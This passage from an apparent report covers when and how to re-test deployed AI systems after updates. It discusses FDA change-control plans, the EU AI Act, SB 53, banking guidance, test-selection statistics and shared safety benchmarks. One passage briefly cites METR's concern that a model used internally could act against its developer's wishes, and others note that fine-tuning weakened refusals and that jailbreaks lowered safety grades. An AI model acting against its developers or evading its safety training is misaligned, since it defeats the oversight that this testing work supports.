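Testing on a fixed schedule covers unannounced updates and gradual shifts in what customers ask. But a regression that begins the day after a quarterly test can last almost three months before the next test, and the retailer pays for each test even if nothing has changed since the last one.

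### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients. A maker must generally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes its future changes when it first applies, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

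According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The August 2025 version keeps the same structure.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining the model on new scans to reduce false alarms. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.
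2. **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

When an update is ready, the maker tests it on data kept separate from the training data and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the update fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

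The comparison with the original device catches small changes that add up. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. If each update loses 1.5 points, every version would pass a comparison with the one before it, and after four updates the device would detect only 84%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because it would be three points worse.

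The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where a plan stops applying:

| Device | Update that needs no new submission | Update that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and detection stays within the agreed margin | The model can now predict a crisis before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this |
| Skin-lesion software | The software runs on more phones with cameras that meet the agreed specification | The software uses a heat-sensing camera or gives its results directly to patients |
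| Ventilator software | Retraining improves the settings for one group of patients, and the maker tests it as planned | The maker does the same retraining but uses a different standard for the correct answers |
| Feeding-tube software | Retraining finds more misplaced tubes | The model also looks for collapsed lungs |

In the ventilator case, the plan covered the change, but the maker did not follow the agreed test. Such departures generally put a device in breach of US law, and the FDA can respond with measures including seizure.

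Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

### What a plan saves

A plan saves the maker a fee and a wait for review. It does not remove the testing, because the maker must still produce and keep the evidence that it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The fees for October 2026 to September 2027, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, are:

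| Submission | Used for | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A device similar to one already on the market | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to an approved high-risk device | $95,510 | $23,878 |
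| Real-time supplement | A minor change to an approved high-risk device | $44,571 | $11,143 |

The 510(k) fee matters most for AI devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations of such devices up to June 2026, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route. A maker that retrained its model every quarter and needed a 510(k) for each update would pay $114,612 a year in fees. If its original submission had included a plan for these updates, it would pay no additional fees for them. Adding a plan later, or changing one, generally requires a new submission.

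Few makers have used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied the years 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers did not use one, which they called a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

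The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the 2024 figure may understate current use. Some makers may also find it hard to predict their updates in enough detail. This would be especially hard for a product built on another company's hosted language model, because the maker, unlike those in the FDA's examples, does not control the model and cannot specify what its next version will do.

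A plan also covers only the maker's changes. A hospital can alter an AI tool's performance by replacing a scanner or changing how its staff take images, and neither step requires the maker to submit anything. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) recommends that hospitals repeat local validation after changes in scanners, software, imaging protocols or patients. It distinguishes this from retraining the model, which will almost always need the vendor's involvement and regulatory review. A hospital may therefore have to pay for a new test even when the maker has made no changes under its plan.

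### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as many medical devices and software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Before selling such a system, the vendor must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses the vendor can do this assessment itself, but an outside body must often assess medical devices.

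The vendor must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes the vendor specified and documented in advance do not count. This resembles the FDA's approach, but a vendor that assesses its own system can write the list of planned changes without a regulator's approval.

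A deployer can also become responsible for the assessment. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives a general-purpose model a high-risk use. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that a chatbot that only helps with administration may have to meet just the Act's transparency rules, while the same model becomes medical software if it gives advice about a particular patient. The retailer's assistant would normally fall into the lighter category, and would then not need a conformity assessment however often its model changed.

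Khan and Saeed also point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can retrain it and so change the behaviour of a medical product built on it, without action by the hospital. The company that built the product still has to show that the product complies, but may have no contractual right to the documents it needs from the model's developer. Khan and Saeed recommend making the supply of those documents a condition of the purchase.

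**Modified general-purpose models.** The Act has separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that, as a guide, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's duties then cover only its modification.

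Few deployers will reach that threshold. Meta trained Llama-2-7b on about 2 trillion tokens, so using a third of its training compute would mean fine-tuning on roughly 670 billion tokens. The Alpaca dataset has fewer than 10 million, yet one pass through it sharply weakened the model's refusals in the experiment described earlier. Llama-2-7b is too small to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, but the comparison shows how poorly compute predicts a change in safety. Fine-tuning below the threshold could still be a substantial modification of a high-risk system that includes the model.

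In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A vendor that repeated only the verification after each of three substantial modifications in a year would pay €9,000 to €22,500. A supporting study estimated that a new quality management system, the company's procedures for meeting the rules, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A vendor does not pay the set-up cost again after each change, so frequent updates spread it over more assessments. These figures are forecasts made before the AI Act became law and are not based on recorded spending. They include no separate estimate for a repeat assessment.

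The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the Act does not require anyone to repeat a conformity assessment, although medical-device law already has its own rules on changes.

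Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore save money by leaving an old system alone, even when an update would make it safer.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

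The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report. They must also follow that framework, and the state can penalise them up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A developer can therefore avoid many reports by choosing a high threshold, but the public can see that choice.

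SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not prescribe specific tests. After a modest update, a developer could apparently report that its earlier risk assessment still holds, if it has good reason to think so. The cost of complying then depends more on how much new testing the developer considers necessary than on which changes trigger the law's requirements.

The law also requires regular reports on models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

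### US banking guidance

Banks use statistical models to set credit limits, detect fraud and estimate losses, and they have had formal guidance on re-evaluating those models for much longer than most industries. US guidance from 2011 called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which sets no fixed interval for validation. The timing now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how extensively it changes, the available data and other practical constraints. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If they need it urgently, they can use it before validation, provided that they consider its limitations and add suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

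This flexibility could save a bank money. If a bank has 200 models and spends $10,500 to validate each one, validating them every year would cost $2.1 million a year, while validating them every three years would cost an average of $700,000 a year. The bank could spend some of the difference on the models that change most often or affect the largest loans. Less frequent validation could also leave a gradual decline in a model's performance unnoticed for longer, although the guidance recommends monitoring between validations.

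The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and rapidly changing. It therefore sets no specific trigger for a bank to revalidate a customer-service assistant like the retailer's, though the agencies still generally expect the bank to choose suitable controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, said the agencies planned to request public comments on banks' use of such systems.

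### Triggers in frontier safety frameworks

The largest AI developers also set their own triggers for re-evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models. The policies mostly concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The table compares the triggers at three companies.

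| Framework | When the company evaluates again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (2025) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | For a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Before releasing a new frontier model, after a substantial rise in an agent's capability, or after a significant change in how it offers an existing model |
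| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | At regular intervals, to see whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", with a further review before release if it has reached one |

*Effective compute* combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured it from the last fully assessed model, so small increases accumulated toward the fourfold threshold for a new assessment. For example, three successive increases of 1.6 times multiply to about 4.1 and would require one. The six-month limit covered improvements that use little computing. The newer policy relies more on a schedule, so Anthropic has to produce a report even when little has changed.

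OpenAI's framework depends more on judgement. It covers a smaller update if the model's capability rises significantly and unexpectedly. OpenAI also has to decide whether a new feature, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, makes its earlier safety reports outdated. Checking new features can catch a risky change that leaves the model itself untouched, but two reviewers could disagree about what is significant.

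None of these triggers would protect the retailer from an ordinary regression. A new model could start revealing customers' addresses without becoming any better at cyberattacks, and these policies would give its developer no reason to run the retailer's privacy tests.

### A minimum testing period before internal use

Many release rules start to apply after a company has already begun using a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how frontier developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

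METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing just before release comes too late for some risks. By then, an employee could have misused the model, the model could have acted against the company's wishes, or an outsider could have stolen its weights. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to forecast them before training begins.

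One way to do this would be to set a minimum testing period during which only testers could use a new model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for evaluating most systemic risks by most methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. In 2025, METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active testing. These figures indicate how long a serious evaluation takes, but they do not show that 20 days would catch more problems than ten.

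The main cost would come from delay. If a new model would save 1,000 employees half an hour each working day, and an hour of their time costs $100, waiting 20 working days to use it would cost the developer $1 million. That cost may be reasonable for a model that can break into computer networks, but not for a small correction to a model that has already passed its tests. If a developer produced a new version every week and each one had to wait that long, it would have about four versions in testing at once, and its staff would always be using a model at least four weeks old.

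A waiting period that applied only to public release would leave the internal risks in place. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the developer also delays further development and internal use. A minimum waiting period before internal use would meet only part of that condition, because the developer could still train the next model.

A company could also let the 20 days pass without testing much, so the rule would have to require specific tests as well as a wait. Someone independent would need to check that the company ran them. The wait makes most sense for a model that is much more capable than the last fully tested one, or one that will get access to the internet or the company's own code for the first time. For smaller updates, a shorter set of tests could replace the wait, as long as the developer compares each version with the last fully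 tested one. An urgent safety fix would need an exception, because otherwise staff would have to keep using the faulty version for another four weeks.

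## Choosing which tests to run again

Laws and policies can require a new test, but they often leave the organisation to decide which test cases to run. The retailer budgets $10,500 to test a model swap and $500 to check a prompt edit. It can save money by running a short check after every change and the full suite only when the short check finds a problem. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record what changed and when, along with the versions of the model, prompt, harness and documents in use.
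2. List the behaviours that the change could affect.
3. Run the tests for those behaviours, plus a fixed set of tests that the retailer runs after every change.
4. Compare the results with those of the previous version and the last fully tested version on the same cases.
5. Run the full suite if the difference crosses a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise, release the change and save the results.

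A checklist helps people list the behaviours a change could affect, because they tend to think only of the one they meant to change. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) groups failures into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse.

The expected cost is

cost per change = short check + chance of a full test × full test

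If two of the retailer's 24 prompt edits in a year cross the threshold, it spends $12,000 on short checks and $21,000 on full tests, a total of $33,000. Running the full test after every edit would cost $252,000. The $33,000 excludes the harm from any regression that the short check misses, so the choice of tests matters as much as their number.

### A prompt edit

Suppose a manager adds a sentence to the system prompt saying that customers can return November and December purchases until 31 January. The edit should affect answers about returns and decisions about refunds. It could also affect other answers, because the model receives the whole prompt with every request.

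Of the retailer's 1,000 test conversations, 120 concern returns and refunds. The fixed set contains another 100 on behaviours that must not fail, such as protecting addresses and passing anyone who mentions suicide to a member of staff. Staff first correct the expected answers for holiday purchases. The retailer then runs each of these 220 tests ten times with the old prompt and ten times with the new one, all on the same day. If it relied on saved results for the old prompt, it might mistake the effects of an unannounced model update for effects of the edit.

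At the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, the short answers cost $15 per prompt, compared with $68 for the whole suite. For agent runs, the cost falls from $1,360 to about $300. The saving in staff time matters more. If the automated grader flags 12% of the tests, as in the earlier example, people read about 26 answers instead of 120, which takes a little over four hours instead of 20.

Suppose the new prompt wrongly extends the deadline for purchases made in March, and six of the 120 returns tests fail. Staff can trace the failures to the new sentence, rewrite it and repeat the short check. But if the assistant also fails to transfer a suicidal customer to staff in three of ten runs, the edit has changed a behaviour unrelated to returns. The retailer should then run the full suite, because other behaviours may have changed too.

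### A model swap

A new model can change any of the assistant's behaviours, so it must pass the full suite before it is approved. The short check can still save money, because a model that fails it can be rejected without a full test. Suppose the retailer is considering three models that each cost as much to run as Sonnet 5.5. Running all 1,000 tests as agent runs on all three would cost $4,080 in computing. If the retailer runs the 220-test short check on all three and the full suite only on the best one, it pays about $2,260.

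Hugging Face describes a public version of this approach, called Flash-HELM, which gives every model a test that needs little computing power and uses more only on the top candidates.

The type of model change offers some guidance on what to test first. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models that write computer code. Fine-tuning on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, while merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the libraries its code needed. Readability changed little. These models are old, and a retailer cannot assume that a customer-service assistant would show the same pattern.

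Early results can also guide the order of the remaining tests. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) sorts a test suite into groups of similar cases that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed. It runs a few cases from each group on the new version and checks the logs for signs of trouble, such as an agent switching back and forth between reading and editing code. It then prioritizes the groups where the new version seems to have deteriorated most. This found regressions sooner than a random order, but Muse and colleagues tested it only on agents that repair software. A small sample from each group could also easily miss a single conversation in which the assistant leaks an address.

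### Why tracing works for code but not for model weights

Programmers have a more reliable way to select tests for ordinary software. Suppose the retailer's refund tool has one function that calculates the amount and another that sends the confirmation email. A program can record which functions each test uses. If an engineer changes only the email function, a test that never uses it should give the same result, provided the record is complete and nothing else has changed.

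Choosing which tests to run again takes care even for code. Many coding agents ask a language model to judge which tests are relevant to a change. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an agent may miss a regression if the model leaves out a relevant test, and may reject a correct repair if the model includes an irrelevant one. Tools that analyse the program's dependencies exist, but according to the survey these agents do not yet use them, and those available for Python can still miss relevant tests.

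In a language model, the same weights contribute to answers about refunds, addresses and many other subjects, so a record of which weights each test used would link almost every test to almost every change. Because the weights are shared, training on harmless everyday instructions could weaken a model's refusals in the experiment described earlier. She and Lin likewise write that a change to an AI agent does not directly show which questions it will affect. A prompt edit is also hard to trace, because every conversation uses the prompt.

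For some changes to other parts of the assistant, the retailer can trace which tests are affected. When a document changes, it can repeat the document search for all 1,000 tests without generating any answers from the language model. It then reruns only the tests for which the search now returns different text.

The retailer can use recorded conversations to test changes to the harness. *Chronicle* (2026) saves the model's replies and the tools' results from a failed agent run. An engineer can then run new code at chosen steps and take everything else from the recording. In a trial with six recorded failures, a full replay needed no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The engineer can use this method to check whether a new check in the harness would have stopped a wrong refund, but would have to run a new model at that step to see what it would have said.

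### Release gates in *Test Before You Deploy*

The retailer also needs rules for acting on the results. In their April 2026 paper, Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers write these rules before an update arrives. In their framework, *production contracts* define acceptable behaviour in measurable terms. The deployer groups the cases in a test suite by risk and scores each group separately. *Compatibility gates* then block an update and start a review if any group breaks its contract.

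Their example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its structured data must have the correct format, and its code must contain no security violations. Because each group has its own threshold, better database code cannot compensate for a security fault. The retailer could likewise allow no address leaks but accept a few awkwardly worded answers about delivery times.

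Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times on each model. They collected the answers, at most 875 in total, by hand through Claude's web interface.

Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across the models, but output for tasks involving JSON, a common format for structured data, changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information the prompt had not requested. Some models returned empty data because of security concerns. Any of these changes could break a program that expects a particular format.

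The trial shows that separate groups can reveal such problems, but not that the gates lead to better release decisions. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition, and they acknowledge that their prompts may not cover the behaviours that matter. The groups were also small. A group of eight prompts with five runs each gives only 40 runs. Even if all 40 were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

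### Measuring how many outcomes change

A deployer can also count how often two versions handle the same request differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome

For the retailer, the types might be answering, declining, passing the customer to staff and issuing a refund. Suppose the new version answers 20 customers whom the old version passed to staff, and passes 20 others to staff whom the old version answered. The total number passed to staff is the same, but 40 of the 1,000 outcomes have changed, so D is 4%. Staff can read those 40 conversations first. If the 20 customers who no longer reach staff include people in distress, the change is dangerous.

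A high D does not prove that the new version is worse, since an update may correct earlier mistakes. Some outcomes will also differ by chance, as they do between two runs of the same version.

D cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version correctly gives a customer 30 days to return a coat and the new one gives 90, D misses the error because both versions answered. It would also miss a new version that adds a stranger's address to an ordinary delivery update or refunds $200 instead of $20. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how many regressions D would find.

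### How item response theory selects questions

Researchers have also looked for ways to shorten the test suite itself. Many use *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of past results. For AI systems, each test-taker is a model or a version of an agent. A common form of the theory gives the probability of passing a question as

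P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The value a, called *discrimination*, describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The amount that one answer reveals about the model's ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

If a is 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25 units of information. A question with a 90% chance provides 0.09, and one with a 99% chance provides about 0.01. The tester therefore learns little from a question that the model will almost certainly pass.

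An *adaptive test* uses this to choose questions one at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the most informative question to give next. A fixed short test gives every model the same selected questions.

She and Lin compared both approaches on their data-analysis agent, whose full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They used 287 earlier runs to select questions and 287 later ones to check the results. With 200 questions, the best adaptive test's estimate of the full score was off by an average of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.4 points for a fixed set covering the whole range of difficulty and 1.8 points for a random sample.

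The team adopted the fixed sets because it can run all the questions at once and compare results on the same questions after every change. She and Lin recommend choosing a new set after major changes and periodically running the full test to check that the short one still matches it.

All these methods need past results for each question. Ndzomga estimates that a benchmark needs results from five to ten agents before a shortened version is reliable, and from about 15 before it is stable. At three model swaps a year, the retailer would need five years to test 15 models. She and Lin had similar accuracy with 14 runs from a single day, so the retailer might manage with results from its prompt edits if it saves the outcome of every test. However, She and Lin's agent was changing little at the time.

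### How much shorter tests save

The savings are largest for benchmarks with short questions and fixed answers. Hugging Face reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing for HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. Unlike that work, a separate project called tinyBenchmarks used item response theory. It reduced a test of about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

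Two papers apply the theory to safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks that measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 models.

| Study | What it shortened | Reduction | What the short test preserved |
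|---|---|---|---|
| Perlitz and colleagues, in Hugging Face | General language-model tests | 100 to 200 times | Ranking |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Three safety benchmarks, to about ten questions each | 97–99% (about 30 to 130 times) | Approximate score and ranking |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | 80–99.9% (5 to 1,000 times) | Ranking |
| She and Lin | One company's agent test, from 519 to 200 questions | 2.6 times | Score to within 1.0 to 1.4 points on average, and ranking |
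| Ndzomga | Seven agent benchmarks | 44–70% (1.8 to 3.3 times) | Ranking |

Hugging Face puts the saving for agent benchmarks at 2 to 3.5 times, slightly more than Ndzomga's percentages imply. These benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, which leaves less to cut. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On the airline customer-service benchmark, this leaves 28 of 50 tasks and saves about $10 of the median $22 cost.

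When agents used an unfamiliar harness, the method still ranked them well but predicted their actual scores much less accurately. Ndzomga advises against using it when someone needs to make a claim about absolute performance, as a retailer does if it has promised to keep wrong answers below 2%.

Careful selection matters less as the sample grows. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that by 50 questions, random samples estimated the full score as well as or better than adaptive tests on five of eight benchmarks. A retailer without a statistician can therefore take a random sample of its ordinary quality tests and lose little accuracy.

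### Why a correct ranking can hide a safety regression

A short test that ranks models correctly may still miss a rare safety regression, because the selection methods favour questions on which models disagree. If every earlier version of the assistant protected customers' addresses, the address tests don't help rank the versions, so these methods drop them. But the retailer expects every version to pass those tests, and keeps them to find out if one doesn't.

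The published methods drop such questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed those on which every model had the same result, and Spagliardi and colleagues discarded those with almost no variation. Ndzomga excludes any task that more than 70% of earlier agents passed. These choices make sense for comparing models, but they would remove the 100 tests in the retailer's fixed set.

Suppose an update makes the assistant leak an address in five of the 1,000 tests and changes nothing else. The score on all 1,000 tests falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the average error of She and Lin's short tests. A random sample of 100 tests has only a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. A sample of the tests expected to be most informative would probably include none of the five, because every earlier version passed them.

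She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that almost always passed or almost always failed. This estimated scores less accurately than the other methods at the same cost. It would be even worse for safety tests, because the system would record a pass for an address test without running it.

Models with similar measured abilities can also behave differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that could not be told apart on any of eight benchmarks using a 40-question test. Across the benchmarks' roughly 5,000 questions, the typical pair still disagreed on 1,052. Some of those disagreements would be chance variation between runs, but a similar score is weak evidence of similar behaviour.

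None of these studies measured how many regressions a short test would miss. She and Lin acknowledge this and suggest comparing release decisions based on short tests with those based on the full benchmark. Researchers could make this comparison using pairs of versions with known safety regressions. Until they do, a high correlation between rankings is not a good reason to remove a safety test.

The retailer can avoid most of the problem by shortening only its quality tests. Running its 100 fixed safety tests ten times each costs about $7 for short answers and $136 for agent runs, so dropping them would save little. It can also run a different tenth of the remaining 900 tests after each prompt edit. With 24 edits, every test would run at least twice a year, and the retailer would eventually find some of the regressions its first check missed.

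Short tests are better suited to spotting silent updates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 selected questions from 16 hosted models, compared them with earlier answers, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. At Sonnet 5.5 prices, 500 short answers with grading cost about $3.40, so the retailer could run this check daily. A mismatch would be a good reason to run the full suite, though it would not show that the model had become less safe.

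### Proving that an update stays within bounds

Another approach tries to avoid re-evaluation by limiting the update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, find a range for each of a model's weights such that every combination of values within those ranges meets a chosen requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. To check this, they calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer of the model could produce, then use those to calculate the limits for the next layer. A model with weights outside these ranges might break the requirement, so after further training they move any such weight back to the nearest permitted value.

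The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, but it covers only the chosen requirement. It assumes that the original model already meets that requirement, that the score has a fixed minimum and maximum, and that the test cases are an independent random sample of the situations the model will face. If customers start asking about new subjects, the guarantee may no longer apply.

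It also needs a margin for chance. For a pass/fail score and 95% confidence, the measured failure rate must be below the permitted rate by at least

√(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To prove a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with this formula, the retailer would need about 1.5 million cases without a failure, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. A formula designed for rare failures would need far fewer, but the guarantee would still concern an average. The updated model could fail on different cases from the old one and stay within the limit.

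The calculated bounds become looser as a network gets deeper. In a large model, the safe ranges for the early layers may be so narrow that those layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on a small network for recognising handwritten digits and on ResNet18, a modest image model in which they updated only the final layer after the first task. They also trained a single layer on text representations from larger language models, which they kept fixed, to detect hate speech or classify the sentiment of reviews. The method gave useful guarantees in these tests, though it sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task. They did not apply it to the weights of a whole language model.

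A retailer that uses a hosted model cannot apply the method to that model, because the vendor controls the weights. It could use the method for a small classifier of its own, such as one that detects messages about suicide and alerts staff. If the classifier is a single layer on top of a fixed text model, it closely resembles the systems in the experiments. The retailer could train it on new messages while guaranteeing its average accuracy on the kinds of messages it handled before. If the vendor replaces the underlying text model, the guarantee no longer holds and the retailer has to test the classifier again.

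## Sharing evaluation suites and results

Choosing tests carefully lowers one deployer's bill, but other deployers may still be paying to run the same tests. When a vendor releases a new model, all its customers want to know whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Hugging Face describes similar duplication among professional evaluators. An AI developer pays to run a set of benchmarks, an academic group pays to repeat part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each pay again. They rarely publish the model's individual answers, so the next team has to start over.

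### What sharing could save

Suppose 200 deployers use the same model and each spends $10,000 testing an update:

200 × $10,000 = $2,000,000

If they share one thorough evaluation for $100,000, and each spends another $2,500 on local validation, the total is

$100,000 + 200 × $2,500 = $600,000

Each deployer pays $3,000 instead of $10,000, a saving of 70%. The $3,000 includes $500 for its share of the common evaluation. In the earlier example of a possible address leak, a test was worth $4,800 to the retailer, so it would skip the test at $10,000 but buy it at $3,000, provided the cheaper combination caught as many regressions.

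The saving shrinks as local work grows:

| Local validation per deployer | Total for 200 deployers | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $300,000 | 85% |
| $2,500 | $600,000 | 70% |
| $5,000 | $1,100,000 | 45% |
| $7,500 | $1,600,000 | 20% |
| $9,500 | $2,000,000 | None |

Compared with the retailer's own budget, $2,500 looks optimistic. The retailer spends $10,500 on testing and sign-off for each model swap, including $5,000 for writing and labelling test cases. Even if a shared suite replaced all of that writing and labelling, the retailer would still spend $5,500 on running its own tests, reading the failures and approving the release. Its $500 share would bring the total to $6,000 per swap. Over three swaps it would save $13,500 a year, about 16% of its $86,000 budget. A shared evaluation of the vendor's model would not help with prompt edits or new documents, because those changes are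 the retailer's own.

### Shared test cases: AILuminate

Deployers can share test cases, the software that runs them, or recorded results. The best-known shared set of safety test cases is AILuminate, from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 hazard categories and has 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. A group of AI graders marks the answers. MLCommons publishes results in English and French and has been extending the test to Chinese and Hindi.

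Few deployers could afford to write 24,000 prompts. At 20 minutes per prompt, the rate in the retailer's budget, the work would take 8,000 hours and cost $800,000. Running the prompts would cost far less, about $82 for one pass through the 12,000 private prompts at the Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier.

AILuminate's published grades are more useful to a buyer choosing between models than to a deployer checking for regressions. AILuminate compares each system with a reference system and grades it "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers. If the reference system gives 100, a version that gives 60 and a successor that gives 140 are both "Good", although harmful answers have more than doubled. The deployer would need the number of failures in each category to see the change.

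AILuminate also tests only one message and one reply at a time, so it can miss a model that starts giving unsafe answers after several requests. Its main safety test does not include deliberate attacks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks.

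### Shared software: Inspect

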